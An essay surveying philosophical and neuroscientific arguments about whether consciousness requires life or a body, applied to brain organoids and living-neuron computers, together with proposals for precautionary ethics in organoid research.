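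The philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred to reverse-engineer organisms by working out what natural selection had designed each part to do. Replying to Dennett, Thompson (2012) admitted that grief for Varela, who died in 2001, had affected how the book treated the issues on which Varela and Dennett disagreed, and said he would now aim for more balance. He still thought Dennett's criticism was mostly opinion and rhetoric.

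In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works in the same tradition, pointed out that autopoiesis alone can't explain why sugar would matter to a bacterium. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a system either keeps producing itself or falls apart. A cell could be autopoietic and merely withstand changes until one of them killed it, so autopoiesis doesn't make one surviving state better for the cell than another. To fill this gap, Di Paolo proposed adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself with respect to the conditions of its own survival.

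A merely autopoietic cell sustains itself until it no longer can, and then it dies. An adaptive cell also responds to whether it is getting closer to that point or further from it. When its reserves are running down, it swims away or switches to another food before it is too late. For an adaptive cell, some states are better than others, and it treats them differently, which looks like a first step towards feeling good or bad.

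Acting on a trend before it is too late is only a first step, though. A robot vacuum cleaner does this when it returns to its dock as its charge runs low. A defender of Di Paolo can answer that a robot with a flat battery still exists and will work again once recharged, so it never risked its own existence. This seems right, but it means that adaptivity counts only in a system that also keeps itself in existence.

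### Seth's argument from the regulation of the body

Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, connects life to experience through an account of how the brain works. His article, published online in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in April 2025, starts from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain continually predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions that turn out wrong. On this view, conscious perception is the brain's current best guess about the causes of those signals. Someone who sees a coffee cup, for example, is experiencing the brain's guess that a cup is there, which the brain keeps correcting using the light that reaches the eyes from the cup.

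The brain also receives signals from inside the body, and Seth thinks emotions and moods are best guesses about the body's condition. These guesses mainly serve to control the body. When a person stands up, for example, their blood pressure has to rise briefly or they may faint, so the brain's raising it matters more than knowing its exact value. Predictions about the body can therefore work as targets, which the brain meets by changing the body, through active inference.

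This might explain why emotions feel the way they do. Visual experience presents objects laid out in space, which suits predictions used to find out what is there. Fear and contentment instead present things as going badly or well, as might be expected if the predictions behind them help keep the body within safe limits. Seth suggests that the need to stay alive may have driven the evolution of the brain's predictive machinery in general. He also speculates that all other experience may rest on a shapeless feeling of simply being alive.

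By this reasoning so far, a robot with a body to maintain might qualify. Seth excludes it because in a living brain even the individual neurons maintain themselves, so there is no level at which the system is only hardware. He cites Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who proposed in 2023 that some spikes protect neurons from the damaging by-products of their own metabolism. If they are right, a neuron's signalling is partly the same activity as its self-maintenance, and an engineer couldn't copy one into silicon without the other. Seth then uses the free energy principle to argue that metabolism, self-production and perception all minimise what is in some physical sense the same quantity. He concludes that consciousness depends on living matter and that only living systems have it.

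Seth adds an argument about time in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay in Noema. A program performs the same computation whether a microsecond or a million years passes between steps. A living cell can't wait like that, because it is always decaying and has to keep repairing itself.

The argument is most convincing about emotion, since hunger and fear are clearly related to keeping a body alive. It is much weaker as a reason to rule out experience in everything that isn't alive, because bodily regulation could shape all human experience without being necessary for every kind of experience. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute what the equivalence between metabolism and perception means, and he says his case is "not watertight" and may be entirely wrong.

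Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of biology but thinks his reliance on predictive processing is "probably a wrong turn". According to Christian de Weerd's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Godfrey-Smith instead uses the metabolism and large-scale dynamics of nervous systems to explain how an animal comes to have a point of view. The biochemist Nick Lane looks for the basis of feeling in the voltage across a bacterium's membrane, which metabolism maintains and which reflects the cell's condition. In animals, he gives a similar role to mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, which descend from bacteria. He proposes that anaesthetics work by disrupting them.

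### Necessary, sufficient or merely informative

Seth uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that life is necessary for consciousness but may not be sufficient. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the term, meant that conscious states are irreducible higher-level properties of what goes on in the brain. Biopsychism, which the biologist Ernst Haeckel discussed in 1892, is the claim that life is sufficient for consciousness, so every living thing is conscious.

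If biopsychism is true, every dish of living neurons contains experience, but so does every dish of living skin cells and all dough with live yeast in it. If life is necessary but not sufficient for experience, a living culture could be conscious, but being alive doesn't show that it is. Seth leaves open what separates conscious living things from the rest, apart from suggesting that some organisms may not need to combine many kinds of signal to survive.

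Seth also separates an epistemic version of his view from an ontological one. On the epistemic version, we can understand human consciousness only if we take into account that humans are living, self-sustaining organisms. On the ontological version, consciousness itself depends on a living substrate. A person could accept the epistemic version and still expect conscious machines, just as understanding a bird's wing requires knowing about feathers even though aeroplanes fly without them. Seth finds the epistemic version easier to defend, but he favours the ontological version, the only one of the two that limits which things could be conscious.

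### Where organoids fit among Seth's scenarios

Seth sorts the ways in which artificial consciousness might come about into five scenarios, according to what consciousness turns out to depend on.

| Scenario | What consciousness would depend on | What could then be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Along for the ride | Computation, with consciousness arriving as intelligence grows | Ordinary AI, once it is clever enough |
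| Theory-based computational | Particular computations, such as sharing information across a "global workspace" | Ordinary AI that engineers design to perform them |
| Substrate-dependent computational | Computations that only certain materials can perform | Some brain-like hardware, or perhaps only living systems |
| Substrate-dependent, weak | Functions other than computation, such as electric fields or fine-grained timing | Any system whose material supports those functions |
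| Substrate-dependent, strong | Properties of living material, such as metabolism | AI that is in some sense alive |

Seth leans towards the last row, though he doesn't insist that life must be carbon-based. He cites the organoid intelligence programme in the notes to his version of this table, and his article lists machines that contain living neurons among the alternatives to conventional computing, with a link to the CL1. Such machines fit the last row best, because they contain metabolising cells. They could also belong in the third row, which includes "mortal" computation, the kind that can't be separated from the hardware that performs it. For example, nobody can copy what a CL1's neurons have learned into a fresh culture.

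Seth is less sure about tissue that has no body. He thinks that if his argument is correct, having a body and living in an environment are very important, and perhaps necessary, for consciousness because they are central to the need to stay alive. But he allows that consciousness might be biological without requiring either, and he calls brain organoids an interesting test case because they typically lack both.

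Combining an organoid with conventional hardware complicates the case. De Weerd observes that such a machine might have both the biological properties that life-based theorists care about and the computational properties that their opponents care about, combined in a way not found in any animal. Biological naturalists have hardly discussed whether this difference from animals matters. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on Seth's article, concludes more broadly from hybrids of evolved and engineered material that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of.

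### Do the arguments show that life is necessary?

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it should matter. An argument for their view has to establish both. The philosopher Leonard Dung reconstructs Seth's case as an argument that only living systems can be conscious, with two premises. The first is that only living systems have some feature, and the second is that this feature is necessary for consciousness. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, collects replies to Seth that attack each premise.

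Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, doubts that the features belong only to living things. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to build AI systems, some experimental chips run in continuous time, and robots have bodies. If self-maintenance is useful, engineers may build that too. Schwitzgebel goes further and argues that a robot could be autopoietic, for instance if it continually renewed a shell that acid was eating away, and that a desktop computer arguably already is. Kleiner thinks biological naturalists must therefore either name a definite property and risk having to call some future machine alive, or keep changing their criterion to whatever machines can't yet do.

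Seth could accept a robot that really rebuilt itself from the molecules up, because it would fit his view that conscious AI would have to be living AI. He could also insist that only the cellular version of a property counts, but then he would need to explain why that version matters.

Kleiner's own solution is to define biological naturalism without mentioning life. He starts from Hilary Putnam's 1967 definition of functionalism, which described organisms as probabilistic automata, abstract machines that move between states with set probabilities. Kleiner allows any mathematical description in place of the automaton. A kind of description captures the capacity for pain if it meets three requirements:

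1. Every organism that can feel pain has a description of that kind.
2. No such organism divides into parts that each have a description of that kind.
3. For each description of that kind, there is a set of sensory inputs such that an organism with that description is in pain when, and only when, it receives some of them.

Biological naturalism is then the claim that no kind of description meets all three. This version avoids having to define life, and it would exclude any machine that engineers build to a formal specification. Neurons on a chip wire themselves up without such a specification. But the claim doesn't identify any feature that a biologist could look for in a piece of tissue.

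Other critics doubt that the features are necessary for consciousness. Matthias Michel points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast can minimise free energy too, and that people keep breathing under general anaesthesia. A biological naturalist can fairly reply that something necessary for consciousness may also be present without it, just as a car needs fuel to run but can have a full tank while parked. This reply answers the objection but gives no evidence that the features are necessary.

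Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal sentience, has proposed a way to test whether a biological property is necessary for consciousness. If it is, it should be found in the same species as independent signs of consciousness, such as certain kinds of learning. Nicholas Humphrey thinks consciousness requires warm blood, so if cold-blooded animals turned out to show all the signs, that would count against his view. De Weerd raises two difficulties with this method. Humphrey thinks warmth matters because it speeds up and steadies nerve signals, and a machine might achieve fast, steady signals in other ways. The method also can't test metabolism, because every animal has a metabolism. Birch regards a retreat to such untestable properties as a last-ditch defence, but de Weerd replies that someone might have independent reasons for thinking that metabolism matters.

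One such reason would be an explanation of some feature that every experience must have. Milinkovic and Aru, whose work de Weerd discusses, argue that in brains, unlike digital computers, large-scale activity can't be separated from what happens at smaller scales, and that this helps explain why experience is unified. Even if this explanation is right, they still need to show that every experience must be unified.

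The best-known argument against the view that consciousness requires biology is a thought experiment from David Chalmers. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, and they keep reporting vivid experiences. If consciousness needed living cells, it would have to fade or vanish without the person noticing, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. Seth answers that no silicon part could do exactly the same job. Neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and because it passes straight through cell membranes, a replacement would have to detect it at an unworkable number of places. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could perform the operation, but it is a weaker reply to Chalmers's narrower conclusion that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, whichever materials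 can support that organisation.

A cultured-neuron processor has living cells but lacks most of the brain's organisation, the reverse of Chalmers's thought experiment, so the intuition he relies on doesn't help us decide whether the processor is conscious.

### Different links between biology and experience

*In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) shows that people who say consciousness is "closely linked" to biology may mean different things. Some mean that every experience is a biological state. Others mean that every experience has a biological base, a physical state that guarantees the experience under the laws of nature, whether or not the two are identical. On hybrid views, the base is only partly biological and may include a relation to the thing perceived, for example. On what Saad calls tethering views, a wholly non-biological base occurs only together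 with biological states under the laws of nature, perhaps because only a working brain can produce it.

All of these views rule out conscious AI and imply what Saad calls the biological requirement, that in our world nothing has experiences unless it has biological states. Saad recommends that debates about whether a non-biological machine could be conscious focus on this requirement, but he doesn't defend it.

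Living tissue already has biological states, so the requirement settles very little for it, and the differences between the stronger views become important. If some pattern of activity in neural tissue is enough to guarantee an experience, an organoid that produced the pattern would have that experience, with or without a body. If the experience also requires a body's capacities for sensing and movement, an organoid without a body would have no experience, even if it produced the same pattern.

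### Conditions to check against a piece of tissue

Life-based theorists disagree about which of the following conditions are necessary for experience, and only a biopsychist would consider being alive sufficient. But each condition is specific enough that we can ask whether a given piece of tissue meets it.

- The tissue produces its own components and its own boundary, as Maturana and Varela's definition requires. The answer may differ for the single cells and for the tissue as a whole.
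- It has to keep working in order to exist, as Jonas said of organisms, and can't be switched off and on again.
- It is adaptive in Di Paolo's sense: it registers that it is approaching the limits of its own survival and acts to move away from them.
- Things in its surroundings matter to it because of its own needs, as sugar does to Thompson's bacterium, and not only because an experimenter has set it a goal.
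- Its neural activity predicts and controls the bodily conditions that keep it alive, as in Seth's account of emotion.
- It combines several kinds of signal, from a body and from the world outside, in the service of staying alive.
- Its signalling is bound up with its metabolism, as Seth and Lane think it is in neurons.

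## The argument that neural tissue without a body is not conscious

An organoid is alive, but there may be other reasons to doubt that it is conscious. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (2024), James Croxford and Tim Bayne, philosophers at Monash University in Melbourne, offer the reason that it has never had a body. Their argument doesn't rely on metabolism or self-production, so even someone who expects computers to become conscious could accept it.

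1. Researchers should take precautions on behalf of a kind of tissue only if there is reasonable suspicion that it can be conscious.
2. No theory of consciousness has enough support among experts to justify that suspicion by itself, so it is better to look for constraints that most theories share.
3. Most theories fit two constraints. Only a brain with a history of having a body and interacting with the world has a genuine chance of being conscious, and only systems that use representations are candidates for consciousness.
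4. Organoids without bodies have no such history and are very unlikely to use representations.
5. There is therefore no reasonable suspicion that they are conscious.

Croxford and Bayne think each constraint gives a strong reason for doubt, but they don't claim to have shown that organoid consciousness is impossible.

### Which organoids the argument covers

The argument is about disembodied neural organoids, which have no sensory input from a body or environment and no motor output. Some are regionalised: technicians add chemical signals to steer the stem cells into forming one part of the brain. Others are unguided and form several regions by themselves, but haphazardly, so a region may appear twice or not at all.

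Croxford and Bayne exclude from their argument organoids that researchers have transplanted into animals or connected to a robot or computer. They say such systems could satisfy both constraints, and that there may be a strong case for precaution in creating and using them. The argument therefore does not settle whether a CL1 in a closed loop is conscious, and whether a simulated world can substitute for a body is a separate question. The argument applies most clearly to the organoids that biologists grow to study disease, and to FinalSpark's organoids before anyone puts them on electrodes. The organoid in the Braille experiment is a borderline case, because it received information about the outside world, but only in an open loop.

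### Reasonable suspicion

Croxford and Bayne think precaution is appropriate when consciousness is "a live possibility given assumptions that command broad assent" among experts. Newborn babies meet this standard, as do some patients with severe brain damage and many kinds of animals.

Being unable to rule out consciousness is not enough to justify precautions. Under some accounts of consciousness, there is a serious possibility that plants, large language models or even expander graphs (a type of highly connected mathematical network) are conscious. If every such possibility justified precautions, they would be needed for almost everything.

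Requiring "broad assent" makes the standard fairly demanding. If a third of experts held a theory on which organoids were probably conscious and the rest rejected it, many people would want some precaution, but it isn't clear that Croxford and Bayne's standard would require any. Other philosophers use less demanding standards, and some of them reach different conclusions about the same tissue.

### Why they don't start from a theory

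Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend integrated information theory, recommend applying the best theory of consciousness to an organoid to find out whether it is conscious. A common objection is that nobody can tell whether a theory is right without already knowing which things are conscious.

Croxford and Bayne think this objection goes too far. Researchers can begin with a tentative list of conscious things, use it to develop a theory, and then use the theory to correct the list. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this epistemic iteration and uses it to explain how scientists came to measure temperature. They couldn't check early thermometers against one they knew to be accurate, but they still improved their instruments and their understanding of heat together.

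Their own objection is that consciousness science hasn't got far enough with this process. One review counted 22 neurobiological theories, and the number seems to be growing. A neuroscientist can apply a favourite theory to an organoid, but the result gives colleagues who reject the theory little reason to suspect that the organoid is conscious.

Tests for consciousness don't solve the problem either, because most require a patient to hear a sound or follow an instruction. A test that stimulates the cortex directly could in principle work on an organoid, but nobody knows what score would indicate that it has experiences.

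### The embodiment constraint

Croxford and Bayne could have argued for a stronger requirement than a history of embodiment. Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli have compared perceptual experience to digestion. A stomach outside a body isn't digesting anything, even if it goes through the same internal states as one inside a body, and on their view a brain without a body isn't experiencing anything either. This would rule out perceptual experience in organoids, but it depends on the contested claim that such experience is a relation between an organism and its surroundings, and it has little bearing on dreams or thoughts.

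The embodiment constraint is compatible with the more common view that experience depends only on what happens inside the brain. It requires a body because a brain probably can't develop the organisation needed for consciousness without one. Croxford and Bayne call this "externalism-lite".

Croxford and Bayne apply the constraint even to the view that conscious states simply are brain states, which might seem to favour organoids. Most brain states are probably not conscious, including those in dreamless sleep, deep sedation and epileptic seizures, so someone who holds this view needs a reason to think that organoids have conscious ones. The only brains known to have conscious states grew in bodies. Croxford and Bayne compare this to reading. We can imagine a creature that could read without ever having encountered text, but every actual reader has had long practice with words.

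Every known conscious brain has had a body, which is some evidence against consciousness in neural tissue without one. But this sample can't show that the body is what matters, because the familiar vertebrate brains in it also had a blood supply, a brainstem and at least several million neurons. The claim that consciousness requires a body needs evidence about what a body contributes to a growing brain.

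Croxford and Bayne draw on developmental biology to argue that neural tissue without a body is not conscious. Genes direct the brain's initial wiring, and neural activity then prunes some connections and strengthens others. Much of this activity comes from the body, even before birth, as organs send signals to the brain and the fetus moves in the womb.

Cataracts show how much early input can matter. If a child is born with cataracts in both eyes and surgeons remove them after the age of ten, the child's vision is permanently less sharp than normal, and the child has difficulty perceiving shape and form. An adult who develops cataracts and has them removed decades later recovers normal vision immediately. Evidently, the adult's visual system acquired something in childhood and kept it through years without clear input, while the child's visual system could no longer fully acquire it by the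 time of the surgery.

The cataract findings are good evidence about vision, but they support the embodiment constraint only indirectly. The children were conscious throughout, and after surgery they could see, though poorly. They also had hearing, touch and a body to move, while an organoid has none of these. Croxford and Bayne infer that such complete isolation would prevent consciousness from developing at all, rather than make it strange. They may well be right, but findings about children who lacked only one kind of input can't show this.

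### Dreams, stimulation and islands of awareness

People can have vivid experiences while asleep and largely cut off from the world, which might suggest that consciousness doesn't need a body. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) describes more extreme cases. At some doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from the body and the outside world, yet patients can have intense and sometimes terrifying experiences. Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, can leave patients so unresponsive that they appear brain-dead. Some who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

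Croxford and Bayne answer that all these brains had spent years in a body before losing contact with it. The cases show that a mature brain can sustain experience with little input, but not that a brain could develop this ability without ever having received input.

They give a similar answer about electrical stimulation. A surgeon can make a patient see or feel something by stimulating the cortex, without involving the eyes or skin. For example, activity in the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex involved in recognising people, can produce an experience of a face. But that patch is connected to the rest of a brain, and nobody has evidence that it would produce any experience if someone cut it out and stimulated it in a dish.

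In 2020, Bayne and his co-authors used the phrase "island of awareness" for a stream of experience that no sensory input shapes and no motor output can express. They considered whether one might exist in a brain kept alive outside the skull, a part of the cortex that surgeons have disconnected, or an organoid, and they left the question open for organoids. An organoid has never interacted with the world, which counts against its being conscious, but it also hasn't suffered the damage that isolates the other two kinds of tissue. By 2024 Bayne had become more sceptical about organoids, though this is consistent with thinking that a brain that has interacted with the world could become an island.

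Surgeons create a possible island when they perform a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy in children. They disconnect a diseased area of cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, studied recordings from ten awake children, taken before the operation and again between seven months and three years after it.

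The team measured how the power P of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency f rises, which follows an approximate rule:

P(f) ≈ c × fˣ

Here c is a constant and x, the spectral exponent, is negative. A more negative x means that slow waves make up more of the activity, as they do in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. After surgery, x became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Its values matched those of children in deep, mostly dreamless sleep, while activity on the connected side of the brain still resembled wakefulness.

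Colombo and colleagues interpret this as provisional evidence of absent or reduced awareness. They are cautious because people sometimes report dreams after waking from deep sleep, and because some patients with the genetic condition Angelman syndrome are conscious despite prominent slow waves. Earlier brain-imaging studies found that the isolated cortex kept much of its normal network structure, and one group thought this meant the cortex might support an island of awareness.

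The isolated cortex grew in a body, so it satisfies the embodiment constraint, as Colombo and colleagues point out. If it is still unconscious, a history of embodiment isn't enough for consciousness. The most likely cause of the slow waves is the loss of input from deeper structures such as the thalamus and brainstem. The healthy hemisphere lost its connections to the isolated cortex but kept its connections to deeper structures, and its activity did not slow significantly. An organoid consisting only of cortex also lacks input from deeper structures.

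*Integrating neural organoids and AI* points out that researchers have long worked with pieces of brain removed during surgery. These can be much larger and more mature than organoids and may have taken part in forming memories, yet few people think they are conscious. The article still calls the usual argument from embodiment too simplistic. The comparison partly explains why, since surgical tissue was once part of a body, and so if it is unconscious, the reason cannot be that it never had one.

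### The representationalist constraint

A representation is a state that stands for something else, as a pattern of activity in the visual cortex might stand for a face. Croxford and Bayne argue that most theories of consciousness treat experiences as representations, though the theories differ on which kind. In global workspace theory, a representation becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. In higher-order theories, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents that state. If either theory is right, a system that represents nothing can't be conscious.

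On some views, a brain state is about faces because of how it relates to faces in the environment. A disembodied organoid has almost no such relations to its environment, which is one reason to think it represents nothing. But many philosophers reject those views, so Croxford and Bayne put more weight on how representations are used.

A representation needs something that uses it as well as something that produces it. Seaweed that washes up in the shape of the word "dragon" isn't an instance of the word unless something treats it as one. In an animal, neural activity that represents a ball on the left can help the animal move left. Croxford and Bayne think it "exceedingly unlikely" that current disembodied organoids can use their activity in this way, and they doubt that future ones could learn to without input from a body or an environment.

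A critic might reply that activity in an organoid has meaning because similar activity in a human brain does. The cortex contains maps of the body, in which neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring areas of skin, and a similar map in an organoid might represent a hand that doesn't exist. Croxford and Bayne doubt that such a map would form properly, because genes produce only a rough version that activity from the body has to refine. Even a perfect map would not be enough to represent a hand, since a 3D-printed model of the cortex has the right layout but represents a hand only if somebody uses it that way.

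It is hard to say what counts as using a representation inside a piece of tissue. Neurons in an organoid constantly respond to one another's spikes. If any such response counted as consuming a representation, organoids would easily meet the representationalist constraint, but so would many simple systems. If consumption means guiding behaviour or regulating a body, disembodied organoids fail by definition, and the constraint becomes largely another way of requiring embodiment. Croxford and Bayne need a definition between these two to make the constraint an independent argument.

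Laptops and self-driving cars clearly use representations, so Croxford and Bayne say that anyone who accepts the constraint should worry more about them than about disembodied organoids. Some people will find this consequence odd.

### Theories that reject the constraints

Croxford and Bayne concede that some theories give no reason to accept the embodiment constraint. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a unified whole, a quantity called phi. An organoid's phi depends on its present causal structure, whether or not it has ever had a body. Koch has suggested that some disembodied organoids would probably have enough phi to indicate consciousness. Substance dualists, who think the mind is not physical, have no reason to accept the constraint either. Neither they nor defenders of integrated information theory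 have to accept that experiences are representations.

They reply that these theories are too permissive to guide precaution. Integrated information theory allows for consciousness in thermostats, and Russellian monism, another theory outside the constraints, attributes consciousness or something like it to the basic components of matter. They argue that anyone who takes precautions over organoids because of these theories should do the same for thermostats and quarks.

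This reply works better against some theories than others. A dualist doesn't have to think thermostats have minds. A defender of integrated information theory can say that consciousness comes in degrees, so a thermostat with a tiny phi deserves almost no concern, while an organoid with a much larger phi might deserve some. But this defence helps only people who already accept the theory, and Croxford and Bayne's standard requires assumptions that most experts share.

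### Missing parts and connections

Some neuroscientists are sceptical mainly because of what organoids lack now. In *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (2024), Kenneth Kosik, who grows organoids at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compares organoids with the requirements of several theories of consciousness and finds that nearly all the theories require anatomy that organoids don't have. He notes that higher-order theories rely on large areas of cortex that integrate information from other areas. Global workspace theory relies on hubs in the frontal and parietal lobes that amplify a signal and spread it widely. Predictive processing requires predictions to travel down through a hierarchy while sensory signals travel up, and the cortical layers that might support this are poorly defined in organoids. Kosik considers integrated information theory a possible but doubtful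 exception.

Organoids also lack the expanded upper layers of the human cortex, where much of the cortex's local computation takes place. Organoids made only of cortex have no thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex and helps control its activity. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, notes that current organoids, like brain-dead people, lack a working brainstem. Experts agree that brain-dead people aren't sentient, so Birch thinks scepticism about current organoids is appropriate, though he sees early signs that later ones might become sentient.

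In Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, says organoids are too small and, more importantly, "don't have the right architecture". The article compares them to a broom closet or a stairwell, which nobody would mistake for a skyscraper.

In Undark's *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious* (2025), the philosopher Matthew Owen suggests that consciousness may belong to a whole subject, such as a person, who uses a brain to exercise it, and not to the brain, which is only a part. If so, and if an organoid isn't a subject, it could never be conscious, however brain-like its activity became. The argument depends mostly on the claim that an organoid isn't a subject, and someone who thinks an organoid might be conscious also thinks it might be a subject. Owen considers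 conscious organoids more likely than conscious AI, since organoids have more in common with human brains. Croxford and Bayne recommend the opposite ranking to people who think experiences are representations.

Kosik combines the anatomical argument with the one about embodiment. When an organoid is spontaneously active, some of its neurons fire in a fairly fixed pattern while others vary, as if available to store information. In Live Science's *'We can't answer these questions'*, Kosik describes an organoid as a vehicle that could encode experience if it had any. He denies that it is an island of awareness, because it has nothing to be aware of. This argument assumes that consciousness must have content, but Kosik treats that as an open question elsewhere in his article.

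### Whether the doubts will last

The anatomical case could weaken as organoids change, and Kosik seems to allow for this by including the word "yet" in the title. Researchers have already joined thalamus-like and cortex-like organoids into assembloids. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, argue that sceptics underestimate this progress. They point out that some scientists doubted whether the central nervous system could develop outside an embryo, until organoids showed that much of this development could happen there.

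Wood and colleagues limit their case to assembloids and to unguided organoids with several regions. Cells in these organoids follow the same genetic programme that produces a conscious brain in a fetus, and begin forming networks without any sensory input. Wood and colleagues therefore ask sceptics to explain why consciousness, out of all the brain's functions, would fail to appear as the tissue matured. They note that gene activity in organoids can resemble that of a fetal brain at up to 24 weeks, and that connections between the thalamus and the cortex form at about 24 to 28 weeks.

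These numbers make the comparison with a fetus look more precise than it is. Kosik warns against assigning a piece of organoid tissue to a stage of development, and an organoid could match a fetus's gene activity without having its wiring. The appeal to a genetic programme also leaves out the body's part in development, which Croxford and Bayne emphasise. Networks may need input to finish forming even if they start without it.

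Wood and colleagues are more persuasive against the claim that organoid consciousness is impossible or decades away than against Croxford and Bayne's more modest claim that there are currently no good grounds for suspecting it. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to be confident that it is impossible or decades away in organoids, but being unable to rule it out isn't a reason to suspect it.

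Greely isn't worried about today's organoids either, but he would worry about an assembloid of 20 carefully chosen organoids, about the size of a mouse brain. Scientists are confident that mice feel pain. If the assembloid's parts connected in the right way, much of the anatomical case against its being conscious would no longer apply, and a sceptic would have to rely on the fact that it had never had a body.

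## The argument for precaution while the question is open

Several philosophers argue that organoids already need protection, although most of them doubt that present-day tissue is conscious. Goddard, Tomaskovic-Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, find no evidence that organoids have any consciousness that matters morally, but also that nobody knows enough to be certain. Protecting tissue that feels nothing wastes time and money and may delay a treatment, but a laboratory that ignores tissue that does suffer could go on hurting it for years without noticing, because the tissue has no way to show pain.

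Neural tissue might be able to suffer even without pain receptors. Birch points to phantom pain, in which the brain produces pain without any signal from the body. An organoid that developed similar pathways for pain, thirst or cold might activate them unpredictably. The comparison is imperfect, since an amputee's brain usually received signals from the limb for years, and an organoid never had a limb. Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, add that a conscious organoid might suffer from sensory deprivation.

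Philosophers who favour precaution disagree about when it should begin and how much it should demand.

### Treating today's organoids as conscious

The philosopher Takuya Niikawa and his colleagues take the most cautious position. They propose that if theories conflict over whether something is conscious, and treating it as unconscious would do it more harm than good, people should assume it is conscious. Theories do conflict over current organoids, since integrated information theory seems to allow for consciousness in them, while theories that require a body rule it out. Niikawa and his colleagues therefore assume that even today's organoids are conscious.

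This assumption would not restrict all research on organoids, because the restrictions Niikawa and colleagues propose apply only to organoids that can feel good or bad, and an organoid could have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They make the assumption mainly so that scientists can move on to asking what kinds of experience an organoid might have. Tissue that resembles the visual cortex might experience flashes of light, for example, and tissue that resembles the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, might have primitive emotions. Researchers would rank organoids by how sophisticated their good and bad experiences could be, and use the lowest-ranked kind that could answer their research question.

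Niikawa and colleagues compare this to smelling vanilla from a closed box. If you already know the box contains ice cream, the smell is good evidence of the flavour, but otherwise it could come from a cake or perfume. Their ranking could help a committee choose between two organoids, but it can't show that either has experiences.

Niikawa and colleagues would also stop assuming that an entity is conscious if the assumption did great harm to others and most theories denied that the entity was conscious. Macaques would keep their protection even if this greatly hindered neuroscience, because most theories agree that macaques are conscious. But if Kosik is right that nearly all theories require anatomy that organoids lack, Niikawa and colleagues could stop treating organoids as conscious once doing so greatly harmed patients.

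### Restrictions that grow with the tissue

Koplin and Savulescu would begin precautions later, when an organoid resembles the brain of a fetus at 20 weeks. Until then, they would regulate it like other human tissue. They see little risk that existing organoids are conscious. Some estimates put the beginning of consciousness at about 25 weeks and of pain at about 30, but Koplin and Savulescu choose 20 because they think nobody can rule out sentience at that stage.

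Beyond that point, researchers would have to show that an experiment was important enough to outweigh the possible harm and that they couldn't do it with non-sentient material. They would use as few organoids as possible and avoid causing severe long-term suffering unless the purpose was critically important. They might give the organoids an anaesthetic or edit their genes to remove the capacity for pain. Mature organoids that could interact with their surroundings might develop more advanced mental abilities, so researchers would also have to test for these and meet any resulting needs, perhaps including a need for company.

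Koplin and Savulescu don't think consciousness would rule out experiments altogether. Mice are conscious and researchers still use them, and a conscious organoid would probably lack the self-awareness and rationality that people usually associate with being a person.

The 20-week line is hard to apply because organoids don't develop in step with a fetus. In *The precautionary principle and the ethical governance of human brain organoid research*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) count the limits of inferring consciousness from similarity among the main problems for precaution. The flat culture in a CL1 has no fetal equivalent, yet it interacts with a simulated environment, an ability that Koplin and Savulescu associate with the most advanced organoids. Niikawa and colleagues object to the line because, on some theories, consciousness could begin well before it.

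The philosopher Andrea Lavazza also thinks an organoid's moral importance would grow with the complexity of its mental life, and he would let ordinary biomedical research continue for now. But once an organoid could plausibly suffer, he thinks researchers should no longer use it merely as a means. He particularly objects to growing conscious organoids to study consciousness, because the experiment could succeed only by creating something that nobody should experiment on. Koplin and Savulescu's rules could permit the same experiment if the benefits were great enough.

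Lavazza gives some weight to the fact that the tissue is human. He and Federico Zilio, citing *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status* (Żuradzki, 2020), worried that precautions based only on consciousness could overestimate the moral status of organoids. In *Regulating Possibly Sentient Human Cerebral Organoids*, Browning and Veit (2023) reply that protection can be proportionate, so an organoid with minimal experience would get minimal protection. They think its only important interest would probably be in not suffering. They see no reason to give human tissue extra weight, since suffering matters in anything that can suffer. Their reply addresses the worry about overestimation only if someone can judge how rich an organoid's experience is likely to be.

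### Sentience candidates

Birch would begin precautions when an organoid becomes a sentience candidate. For that, the evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough for people to identify risks to the organoid's welfare and to design and assess precautions. One credible, evidence-based theory implying that the organoid is sentient is enough to make the possibility realistic, even if sentience isn't probable, so this standard is easier to meet than Croxford and Bayne's.

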